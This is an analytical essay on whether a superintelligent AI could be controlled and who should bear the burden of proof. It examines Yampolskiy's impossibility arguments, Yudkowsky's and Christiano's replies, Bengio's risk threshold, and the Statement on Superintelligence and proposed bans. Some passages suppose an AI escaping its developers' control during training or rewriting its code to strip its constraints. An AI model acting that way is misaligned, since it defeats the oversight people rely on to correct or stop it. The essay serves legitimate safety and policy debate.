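# Can a Superintelligent AI Be Controlled? The Dispute over the Burden of Proof

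## What is being disputed, and what would each side have to prove?

The AI control problem is the question of how people could keep directing artificial intelligence systems that had become far more capable than themselves. It is hardest for a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best humans in practically every field. Nobody has built one yet, and researchers disagree about whether anybody should. Some say companies should not build one because nobody has proven that people could control it. Others answer that fear of losing control is no reason to stop, since nobody has proven that control is impossible.

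It can be true both that nobody has proven control possible and that nobody has proven it impossible. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, has been neither proven nor refuted, and this doesn't make it true or false. The literature on control is in much the same state. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that control is impossible, pointed out in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody had formally established that it was possible. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he repeated the complaint and found no proof or rigour in the "uncontrollability camp" either. That paper tries to fill the gap on his own side. Work continues, and Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes sections on assessing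 the risk of losing control and on verifying that a system works as specified.

The problem is drawing a conclusion from the missing proof alone, which logicians call an argument from ignorance. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) quotes the legal scholar Richard Gaskins, who put the hidden structure of this argument as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". To get from the missing proof to a decision about whether to build a superintelligent AI, each side also needs a reason why its opponents should bear the burden of proof. Each side also needs to be clear about what must be proved, because people in this dispute use the same words for quite different claims.

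### Control, containment and alignment

Control here means people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. They might achieve it through containment or alignment. Containment means limiting what an AI can do, to prevent it from acting on the outside world in harmful ways. Alignment means making an AI's aims and behaviour match what people intend.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the proposed methods into limits on a system's capability and ways of shaping its aims, and *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) reproduces his list. The limits include "boxing" (cutting the system off physically or from information), running it on inferior hardware or data, and tripwires that shut it down when it becomes too dangerous. The ways of shaping its aims include programming ethical principles directly and teaching it to stay within set constraints. A proof that no box will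 hold a superintelligence would therefore not rule out a good part of the list. It would also do less damage to the case for control than one might expect, since Yampolskiy reports general agreement that limits on capability are at best a temporary measure.

Yampolskiy also collected more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and related problems. Some authors want machines to remain "strictly under human control", while others want them only to behave "broadly in line" with what their operators intend, a much weaker standard. Yampolskiy himself defines the problem as how people can stay "safely in control" while benefiting from an intelligence superior to theirs. This requires control, safety and benefit together. Proving that people cannot have all three would show that the problem, so defined, has no solution, but not that people would be unable to switch the machine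 off.

He distinguishes four types of control by the ways a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who orders it to stop:

- Explicit control: the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Implicit control: the car stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
- Aligned control: the car goes on to the first rest stop, because its model of the passenger predicts that he wants a toilet.
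- Delegated control: the car does not wait for an order. It stops at a gym, because the system has worked out that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

The system relies less on the passenger's words and more on its model of him with each step down the list. Yampolskiy thinks that explicit control is unsafe because people can give ambiguous, contradictory or malicious orders, and that delegated control leaves the AI in charge. He concludes that no option provides both control and safety.

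That conclusion confuses whether people could control a superintelligence with whether their control would be good. The possibility of malicious orders is a reason to doubt only that it would be good. Delegated control raises the opposite difficulty, because it could benefit people without leaving them in control. If the passenger can no longer cancel the trip to the gym, he does not control the car in the sense used here, even if the exercise does him good. So a proof that some superintelligence would always treat people kindly would not prove that people could control it.

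### Three claims about control

Even when "control" has a fixed meaning, the sentence "people can control a superintelligence" has several readings. Let *d* stand for a superintelligent design and C(*d*) for "people can keep *d* under control". The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", ∀ means "for every" and ¬ means "not".

- The possibility claim: people can keep at least one superintelligent design under control. In symbols, ∃*d* C(*d*).
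- The impossibility claim: people can keep no superintelligent design under control. In symbols, ∀*d* ¬C(*d*).
- The practical claim: people can keep under control the superintelligent systems that they would actually build, with the methods they would then have. In symbols, ∀*d* (B(*d*) → C*ₘ*(*d*)), where B(*d*) means that somebody would build *d*, and C*ₘ*(*d*) means that the available methods suffice to control it.

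The possibility and impossibility claims are exact opposites, so one of them is true regardless of what anyone has proved, but they require different kinds of proof. One controlled design would establish the possibility claim, though its defender would have to show that control of it lasts, and a promising blueprint does not show that. The impossibility claim has to cover every design, including those nobody has thought of. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that calling a friendly AI impossible generalises over every possible mind and every approach anyone will ever devise, so a single counterexample refutes it.

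People have proved impossibility claims before. The ancient Greeks, for example, proved that no fraction gives two when squared. But such a proof needs a property that all the cases share, so people who argue that a superintelligent AI can't be controlled look for theorems, often starting from the halting problem (determining whether a given computer program will ever stop).

Failed attempts to solve a problem are weaker evidence than a proof that it can't be solved. Yudkowsky distinguishes between calling something "impossible" because there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms and calling it that because "I can't see any way to do that". He admits that he had always used the word in the second, weaker sense. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy also quotes, thinks the lack of a solution so far is not very strong evidence that none exists, because early failures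 are little evidence of a problem's difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility.

Anyone deciding whether to build a superintelligence needs to know whether the practical claim is true, and it can be false even if the possibility claim is true. Suppose there were ten superintelligent designs and people could control exactly one. If companies built the three cheapest and the controllable design was not among them, the possibility claim would be true but the practical claim would be false. The practical claim would also be false if a company built the controllable design fifty years before anyone had worked out how to control it.

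In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, adapted from his June 2022 post, Yudkowsky says he is not calling anything impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turn out to work. But nobody has that textbook, and he expects the first serious failure to kill everyone who might have learned from it. Kraus (2025), in a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recalls an earlier post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". That is a forecast about people, so a theorem about machines would not be enough to confirm or refute it.

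A stronger statement, sometimes called the "global" control problem, demands that people control *every* advanced AI, or ∀*d* C(*d*). Yampolskiy reprints a short argument that this problem has no solution. If somebody proves an advanced AI program safe, another person could extract its code, remove the safeguards and distribute the altered copy so widely that nobody can recall it. Or somebody could independently discover an equally capable program that never had safeguards, and distribute that. Either way, there would be an advanced AI that nobody controls. The argument doesn't count against the possibility claim, since it assumes that a provably safe AI exists. It does count against the practical claim if some people would do these things and nobody could stop them.

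### Complete control and bounded-risk control

C(*d*) is also ambiguous. It could mean complete control, which never fails under any circumstances, or bounded-risk control, which can fail but has been shown to have a chance of failure below a stated limit over a given period, such as one in a million per century.

Suppose a team of engineers had shown that their system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The engineers say they have proven control, and a critic says they have not. Both are right, because the engineers mean bounded-risk control and the critic means complete control. The critic then cites a theorem that no method can catch every dangerous action in advance, but this doesn't refute the engineers, who never claimed that theirs could. The two sides have yet to discuss whether a one-in-a-million risk is low enough when everyone's life is at stake, which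 is a real question between them.

Yampolskiy argues that people can hope at best for "safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe, and he does not count partial safety as safety where human extinction is possible. Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* also rejects probabilistic confidence about control and alignment, though it concedes in the same passage that people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematicians' proofs and in ordinary software. If so, no technology has ever met the demand for certainty, and a developer's failure to meet it is no evidence of how dangerous the particular system is.

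Yudkowsky is at least as pessimistic about the outcome, but he asks for far less than provable alignment or certainty. He writes that he would accept a powerful artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a human's) that carried out some crucial task with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He argues that current techniques will not achieve even that. Someone can therefore be pessimistic about control without demanding complete control, and a reply to one position may not address the other.

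The evidence is against complete reliability in today's AI systems. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports the finding that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely. The finding concerns failures such as invented facts and faulty code, not loss of control, and it doesn't include an estimate of how rare these failures could become.

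A bound on risk is hard to get, however. Yudkowsky wrote that a proof of impossibility would have to rule out a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" over many rounds in which an AI modifies itself. The word "cumulative" is important because small risks add up, so a limit on risk means little unless it states the period it covers. Suppose each round carries an independent one-in-10,000 chance of losing control. After 10,000 rounds, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63 per cent. To keep the total below one per cent over the same number of rounds, the risk in each would have to be about one in a million.

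### How a burden of proof works

The side with the burden of proof must make its case, and if it fails, the other side's position stands by default. The standard of proof is how strong the case must be. Courts in the English and American tradition divide the burden into two parts. The burden of production requires a party to bring enough evidence to make the question worth deciding, and the burden of persuasion requires it to convince the judge or jury. As *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) explains, the burden of persuasion determines both who must prove a proposition and to what standard.

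In most civil cases the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. In criminal cases the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a man took some money, the owner should win a lawsuit against him, but a prosecutor should fail to convict him of theft. He then goes free by default, though nobody has shown that he is innocent. These rules let a court decide each case even though it is still uncertain whether he took the money.

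The standard also determines which mistakes a court will make more often. *Burden of Proof* (2012), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes it as dividing errors between wrongly holding people liable and wrongly letting them off. With superintelligence, the corresponding mistakes are forbidding a system that people could control and permitting one that they could not.

Even in law, people disagree about whether higher stakes should raise the standard of proof. Ross observes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that courts apply the same civil standard to a dispute over an overgrown garden hedge as to the removal of a child from its family. Outside court, a sensible person wants better evidence that a spotted mushroom is safe before eating it than before walking past it. Ross would require stronger proof where the punishment is harsher. He would not accept weaker proof just because a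 guilty person might do great harm if released, since a conviction signals to the community that it may blame and punish someone. That reason is specific to criminal trials, so applying it to the licensing of a technology requires a further argument.

A burden of proof often matters less outside the courts. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that the law has to reach practical decisions, whereas people in a discussion often want only to raise or lower their degree of belief. A researcher can give the possibility claim a 30 per cent chance and stop there, but a government considering an application to build a superintelligence has to make a decision, because the project either goes ahead or is held up while it waits.

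Philosophers have a default rule for claims of impossibility. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, quote the philosopher Bill Lycan, who holds that anyone who calls something impossible owes an argument, unless the impossibility is obvious. By this rule, those who say a superintelligent AI cannot be controlled carry the burden of proof. But this helps developers little, because the rule lets them presume only that some controllable design may exist, not that the one they are building is controllable.

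People can easily argue over who has the burden of proof when their claims don't conflict. One reader of *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that it put the burden on sceptics of superintelligence to prove that an existential risk exists, when those who claim that alignment is possible should have to prove their claim. The sceptics would have to show that the systems companies would really build pose such a risk, while the other side would need only one design that works. Both sides could succeed and still have to decide whether to build superintelligence.

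## Why do some hold that control must be proven before superintelligence is built?

Yampolskiy has argued since at least 2020 that proof of control must come before superintelligence. He did so in *On Controllability of AI* and its 2022 journal version, for a wider public in The Hill's *I’m an AI expert* in 2023, and again in a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. He doesn't number his steps, but in order they are:

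1. Computer scientists first make sure that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable problems, and only then spend resources on solving it.
2. Nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the AI control problem is solvable.
3. Where human extinction is possible, partial safety is not safety.
4. The burden of proof therefore lies on those who say the problem is solvable.

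In the announcement that became SciTechDaily's *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), the book's publisher, Taylor & Francis, concluded that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. Yampolskiy is more careful in the 2020 paper. He is writing there about superintelligence, and he regards a program that plays noughts and crosses as fully controllable. He asks only that people consider limited moratoriums and partial bans.

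### Do computer scientists check first whether a problem is solvable?

*On Controllability of AI* cites two sources for this supposed standard practice: Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and an anthology of classic papers on undecidable problems. Both contain proofs that no algorithm solves certain problems, but they are not evidence of how researchers choose what to work on.

The history behind Turing's paper, however, suggests that researchers can make useful progress on a problem before knowing whether it can be solved in general. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method for deciding whether any given formula of basic logic is valid. Mathematicians spent the next eight years finding methods for special classes of formulas, without knowing whether a general method existed. Then Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that there is none, but the methods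 for special classes still work.

Programmers have also relied on methods that are only probably correct. Since around 1980 they have tested whether large numbers are prime with a procedure that has at most a one in four chance per round of passing a non-prime. After 20 rounds, that chance is less than one in a trillion. Nobody proved until 2002 that a fast test with no chance of error exists. By Yampolskiy's rule, researchers should have settled whether such a test exists before investing in the search for one.

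His rule is even harder to apply to the control problem. Nobody can tell which class a problem belongs to until someone has stated it precisely, and Yampolskiy calls this one "poorly understood, poorly defined and poorly researched" in The Hill. He also says the proof should ideally be constructive, meaning it should produce a working method of control rather than only show that one exists, but people can't find such a method before they invest in looking for it.

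The best reply on Yampolskiy's behalf is that the rule applies to building superintelligence, not to research. He wants more funding for safety research, and he agrees with Yudkowsky that people should study the problem in detail before they declare it impossible. A mathematician who spends ten years on an unsolvable problem loses only those years, but everyone suffers if a company builds a superintelligence in the hope that control is solvable and turns out to be wrong. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it depends entirely on the stakes, so his argument doesn't need the claim about computer science.

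### What does the missing proof show?

Yampolskiy looked for academic publications on whether the control problem is solvable and found none, only blog posts, forum comments and researchers' opinions. As he points out, none of these is a proof. Tobias Baumann, for example, put the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 90 per cent, or 80 per cent after allowing for other people's views. Among his reasons were that designers are free to set an AI's goals and internal structure and need only one approach that works. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought that solving the safety problem well enough to go ahead seemed "feasible but not easy".

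However, he also thinks the lack of a proof "speaks loudly" about the dangers of building superintelligence. That would be true if someone would probably have found a proof by now had control been possible. But the lack of a proof is weak evidence when hardly anyone has published on the question.

Yampolskiy holds another view that takes away even this weak evidence. He writes in *On Controllability of AI* that even if people could construct a safe system, proving it safe "would still be impossible". Let S be the claim that a given system is safe and N the fact that nobody has proved it safe. By Bayes' theorem,

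P(S | N) / P(¬S | N) = [P(N | S) / P(N | ¬S)] × [P(S) / P(¬S)].

If nobody could prove safety even for a safe system, P(N | S) and P(N | ¬S) are both 1. The fraction in the first brackets is then 1, so learning that there is no proof should not change anyone's estimate of whether the system is safe.

This view also gives developers a burden of proof they can never meet, which sounds unfair. Yampolskiy could reply that it is fair, because people living below a dam don't have to let an engineer fill it if he can't show that it will hold, even if nobody knows how to calculate the pressure on the rock. I think this justifies stopping the engineer. But if nobody can ever provide the proof, requiring it amounts to a permanent ban, which Yampolskiy would need to defend.

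He may not want one. Near the end of the same paper, he quotes, without objecting, a suggestion that probabilistic assurance from extensive simulations may be the realistic route. Such assurance is much closer to bounded-risk control.

### Is partial safety worth nothing?

Yampolskiy writes that "with respect to potential existential impacts, there is no such thing as partial safety," but he still thinks the size of the risk matters. He ends the paper by saying that making AI safer in proportion to people's efforts is "a lot better than doing nothing," and he describes a compromise in which people give up some capability for some control and face only limited risk. Taken literally, his statement about partial safety would make a one-in-ten risk of extinction no worse than a one-in-a-billion risk, although with eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 800 million in the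 first case and eight in the second.

No technology has met a standard of perfect safety. Aviation regulators require that any failure that would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which engineers conventionally take to mean less than one in a billion per flight hour. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, some people worried that its collisions would create something that would destroy the Earth. The physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth in more energetic collisions for billions of years, which is very good evidence of safety but not a mathematical proof.

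Yampolskiy can answer that neither case is much like superintelligence. After an air crash, other people can find the fault and redesign the aircraft, but he expects humanity to get only one chance at the hardest version of the control problem. There is also no natural record of harmless superintelligences. These differences justify demanding better evidence and setting a much lower limit on risk, though not a limit of zero.

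His better reply concerns time. He holds that every security system eventually fails, and that if yours hasn't, you should "just wait longer". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. *Designing for perpetual control*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his 2024 explanation that the system keeps learning and rewriting its code indefinitely, so each new version would have to be as safe as the one before.

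If the risk of failure in each decade never falls below some fixed amount above zero, he is right that control will fail sooner or later. But the risk might keep falling. If it were one in 1,000 in the first decade and halved in every decade after that, the total risk over all future time would be at most 0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.00025 + … = 0.002, or one in 500.

The question is therefore whether people could make control more reliable faster than the systems became harder to control. Yampolskiy expects the opposite, partly because he thinks every safety patch introduces new vulnerabilities. The analogy with perpetual motion doesn't show that perpetual safety is impossible, because the laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion and he would need an equally general principle to rule out perpetual safety. He also offers an impossibility proof of his own.

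Yampolskiy's demand has a further gap. He deliberately analyzes only the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because anyone who could control that could also control easier systems. But people might be unable to control such a system and still be able to control a superintelligence that cannot alter itself. Yampolskiy replies that advancing technology will eventually force everyone to face the hardest case. Perhaps it will, but a developer who proposes to build an easier system could fairly ask him for an argument about that system. He leaves the boundary between controllable and uncontrollable systems to future work.

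### Who must prove what?

Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on "anyone making a claim that control problem is solvable". A company could avoid that burden by building a superintelligence without claiming anything. A professor who claims the problem is solvable but builds nothing would bear it, although she endangers nobody. If proof is demanded because of the danger, the burden should fall on whoever proposes to build.

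Yampolskiy's demand that companies prove the control problem is solvable is too weak, because such a proof would show only that control is possible. A company's own design might still be uncontrollable. However, he is too strict in rejecting any remaining risk.

The Nautilus article on superintelligence and Russian roulette assigns the burden of proof better. It argues that companies should have to show that their AI products are safe, rather than public advocates having to show that they are unsafe. It appeals to the precautionary principle, which it takes to require positive proof of safety before a technology is deployed. The article is not independent support for Yampolskiy, who wrote it with Tam Hunt, a public policy lawyer and philosopher in Hawaii.

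Proof before deployment might come too late, because a superintelligence could escape its developers' control during training or testing. Hunt and Yampolskiy want companies to stop earlier, and write that they would have supported OpenAI if it had stopped developing more powerful language models and used all its computing power to align AIs of limited capability.

### Bengio's demand for a very low probability

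People can demand strong assurance without believing that control is impossible. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, argues in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that some outcomes, such as human extinction, would be so catastrophic that people should make sure their probability is "infinitesimal". He points out that nobody can demonstrate satisfactory control of even current general-purpose AI systems, much less give clear scientific assurance about a superintelligence. He concludes that people should have very strong evidence before they decide there is nothing to worry about.

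He adds that researchers might still discover a way to control superintelligence, and he calls for a massive effort to find one. He therefore demands bounded-risk control with a very low limit on risk, a standard that somebody could meet in principle.

Some critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss makes even the tiniest probability decisive. Bengio replies that the probabilities here aren't tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. He also says that the argument doesn't depend on infinite losses, because people would find many finite losses unacceptable.

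This answers the comparison with Pascal, but the number deserves some caution because, as Bengio concedes, nobody has a quantitative model of these risks and surveys collect subjective probabilities. Such a survey can show that many experts do not regard the danger as negligible, but it could never show that the risk was one in a billion. A developer would need other evidence for that, and Bengio doesn't say what evidence would be enough or what number counts as infinitesimal.

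Bengio weighs the risk against the harm of delay, and thinks it may be worth finding a cure for cancer a bit later if people use the time to make AI safe, though people would die in the meantime. If, for illustration, a delay did one-thousandth as much harm as extinction, waiting would be worthwhile whenever it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points. A reduction that large is possible if the risk starts at 5 per cent, but not if it has already fallen to one in a million. His argument is therefore stronger as a reason to wait now than as a reason to keep waiting until the risk is infinitesimal.

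### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) records, a large group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition. The nonprofit that organised the appeal published its text as Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence and to keep the prohibition until two conditions hold:

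1. There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. Superintelligence also has "strong public buy-in".

Bengio and Russell signed the petition, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which now carries a later date than the launch, also lists Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Prince Harry. The institute has counted at least 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected. The list is evidence of how widely people share the worry, but most signatories are not experts on whether control is possible.

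A proof shows that a statement follows from certain assumptions, whether or not anyone accepts it, while a consensus is agreement among scientists. Scientists agree that smoking causes cancer without having a mathematical proof. They can also hesitate to accept a proof. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. After working on it for years, the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct.

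The Statement therefore sets a lower standard of proof than Yampolskiy does, but for a more demanding claim. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will be* developed safely and controllably. This is a prediction about actual companies and their methods, so proving that some controllable design exists would not be enough. Even if scientists agreed, the public could still refuse. The Statement does not specify who would decide whether a consensus existed, or how much dissent "broad" allows.

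The institute published a poll alongside it, in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from this that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because some of the 95 per cent may have had no opinion or wanted a well-regulated race.

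### Critics of the Statement

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, collected several replies to it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the Statement counterproductive. He argued that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that enough coordination to prevent this would create an organisation with dangerous power of its own. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

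Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball thought restrictions on child labour were far easier to implement. I think Tegmark's comparison justifies making the demand before working out the details, but gives no reason to expect that governments could enforce it.

Ball's other objection concerns the burden of proof. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" condition worried him because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. The Statement does not use those words, but the difficulty is real. Scientists might need to study very capable systems before they could agree about superintelligence, and a broad prohibition might stop them from building those systems. The more they could learn from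 weaker systems, the less serious this problem would be. Mowshowitz reads the prohibition as covering only work with a substantial chance of directly producing a superintelligence, which would allow most research to continue.

The supporters don't agree about what developers should have to show. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and wants the risk to be very low but "not zero". Bengio, in the press release, asks for systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", through misalignment or malicious use. That is close to complete control, with added protection against human misuse. Russell says the Statement is not a ban in the usual sense, and only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing extinction.

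One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both of the Statement's conditions. Probably very few had scientific consensus and public support before anyone developed them. But Russell points out that the developers of superintelligence themselves warn that it might kill everyone. Their warning is a reason to ask more of superintelligence than people asked of the telephone, whose inventors gave no such warning.

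### The demand in 2026

Yampolskiy has since become gloomier about whether such a demand could work. The Singju Post (2026), introducing the transcript of an April interview, summarizes his view as being that humanity has already lost the battle for control over superintelligence, that bans are largely ineffective, and that developers should turn to narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks. If he is right about bans, settling who has the burden of proof would achieve little, because nobody could stop a developer who failed to meet it.

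Some American politicians have nevertheless taken up the demand. In March, a draft bill from Senator Bernie Sanders's office (2026) to halt construction of AI data centres quoted the Statement's two conditions in its findings. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models.

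Their definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would apply well before an AI far surpassed the best humans. The summary links the regulator's review to the pause and gives no condition for lifting the ban. When Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) appeared on 3 September, the sponsors had not released the full text, and it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

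## Why do others hold that those who predict loss of control must prove it?

Some people who place the burden of proof on the pessimists ask only that anyone who calls control *impossible* prove it. Yudkowsky and Christiano have both argued this way, although both think advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Others say that nobody has shown a serious danger. This is roughly the position of the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, though they give very different reasons.

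### One counterexample would be enough

Yudkowsky (2006) made his argument against the word "impossible" in a chapter he drafted for a book on global catastrophes. He was answering people who told him that a friendly AI was impossible because any sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove its constraints.

He replied that being able to do something is different from wanting to do it. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't now want people to die. Likewise, an AI with good aims would have a reason to keep them. He called the mistake of inferring "would" from "could" the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after an imaginary futurist who reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of them.

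The pill example covers only deliberate changes to an AI's aims, but an AI might also spoil them by accident while trying to improve itself. Yudkowsky suggested that it could check its changes by formal proof, as engineers do with computer chips, but he did not develop the idea.

He argued more generally that a claim of impossibility has to cover every case. The first aeroplane refuted everyone who had said that people couldn't build a heavier-than-air flying machine. But an engineer who promises that a bridge will carry 30 tons can choose a design she understands and leave a safety margin, without having to predict what an arbitrary structure would carry.

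Yudkowsky added that some human minds are nice. This is a counterexample to the claim that no mind can be friendly, but not to the claim that no superintelligence can be controlled, because no human is superintelligent and a nice human may still refuse to take orders.

His other examples were nuclear power and flying to the Moon, which also turned out to be possible. But some goals turn out to be impossible. For some two thousand years, people looked for a way to divide any given angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that there is no such method, without having to examine every attempt. So the logical point shows how much someone who believes a goal is impossible has to prove, but not whether it can be proved.

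Yudkowsky did not find it reassuring either. In the same paragraph, he judged it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would solve it in time. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not contradict what he had written about impossibility. In the terms used here, he had argued against the impossibility claim and had come to expect that the practical claim was false.

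The 2006 chapter criticizes optimists at least as strongly. It opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people will decide too early that they understand it. Yudkowsky thought that not knowing how to build a friendly AI was not deadly in itself, as long as people knew they didn't know. A company could quote him against a critic who called control impossible, but not to show that its own system was safe.

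### How much does an unsuccessful search show?

Christiano discounts early failures because, in his experience, problems that aren't solved in a few attempts are often solved after ten years of effort. He said this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019.

The wording that Yampolskiy attributes to Christiano comes from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, who summarized this interview in his newsletter. Shah wrote that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable in ten years or provably impossible. Christiano's own claim was less clear-cut. He said that if you generated algorithm problems at random, a lot of them would be impossible. Of the possible ones, he said, many would take a year to solve, and many of the rest would take ten or a hundred years.

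This rule implies only that solvable problems tend to yield to a moderate amount of work, not that most problems are solvable. A long and serious search that found no solution would therefore be real evidence of impossibility. Christiano argued that no such search had taken place. He had not been thinking about alignment for very long, and several obstacles that MIRI researchers had considered hard had looked less solid once he worked on them.

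Shah accepted the rule for clean problems but doubted that it applied to AI. Nobody has a formal statement of the alignment problem that avoids intuitive notions such as "trying to do something", so the problem may take longer to solve than a clean algorithmic one. Christiano allowed for this. He thought that if the problem proved really hard, the most likely reason was that every clean version was impossible, which would leave people with a messy version and many separate tasks.

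He also considered the possibility that no procedure could take an arbitrarily sophisticated AI and reliably produce an aligned one. He did not think this would be "necessarily that damning", because people might still succeed almost every time. A proof of this would rule out complete control but not bounded-risk control.

Christiano would nevertheless welcome a convincing argument that alignment is impossible, if it is. Nobody wants to build an AI that destroys what they value, so a clearer case against building it would lead more people to hold back. He thought the researchers at MIRI regarded the difficulty as already known, and therefore despaired when others were unconvinced. He was unconvinced himself, so he was not surprised that others were too. On this view, a practical reason to ask pessimists for a better argument is that, if they are right, it could help prevent the catastrophe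 they predict.

Christiano still thinks AI is risky. In the 2019 interview he guessed that failure to align AI made the future about 10 per cent worse in expectation, though he called the number made up. On the podcast AXRP (2021) he said 10 or 20 per cent. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent.

### Calculating with missing proofs

We can calculate how much the lack of a proof that control is possible should change someone's mind. Someone might start out thinking that there is a 50 per cent chance that control is possible, and that if it is, researchers' search so far would have had a 20 per cent chance of finding a proof. In 100 such cases, control would be possible in 50, and researchers would have a proof in ten of those. Of the 90 cases without a proof, control would be possible in 40. Learning that there is no proof should therefore lower this person's probability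 from 50 per cent to 40/90, or about 44 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to the missing proof of impossibility. If a search would have found such a proof in 20 per cent of the worlds where control is impossible, its absence rules out ten of those 50 worlds. On its own, this raises the probability that control is possible to 50/90, or about 56 per cent. When both proofs are missing, 40 worlds of each kind remain, and the probability is back at 50 per cent.

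More generally, let *p* be the chance that researchers would by now have proved control possible if it were, and *q* the chance that they would have proved it impossible if it were. Let C be the possibility claim and N the fact that both proofs are missing. Then

P(C | N) / P(¬C | N) = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)] × [P(C) / P(¬C)].

The lack of either proof changes the probability that control is possible only if one proof was more likely to have been found than the other. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the observation that proving something impossible is usually much harder than the opposite task, because it often requires a whole new theory. This suggests that *q*, the chance that a proof of impossibility would have been found by now if control were impossible, is smaller than *p*, the chance that a proof of possibility would have been found if control were possible. If *p* is 20 per cent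 and *q* is 5 per cent, the probability that control is possible falls from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent, so the two missing proofs together count slightly against control.

Yampolskiy can't easily use this result, however. He holds that nobody could prove a superintelligence safe even if it were, which would make *p* zero. Then only the absence of a proof of impossibility is evidence, and it slightly favours control. With *q* still at 5 per cent, the probability rises to about 51 per cent. He would answer that he has already offered a proof of impossibility.

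A missing proof is strong evidence only after a very thorough search. To lower the probability of control from 50 to 10 per cent, *p* would have to be about 89 per cent, assuming no comparable search for a proof of impossibility. Ten successive searches would be just enough if each had a 20 per cent chance of success where the earlier ones had failed. In 2020, Yampolskiy found no academic publications on the question, so it is hard to believe that such a thorough search had taken place by then.

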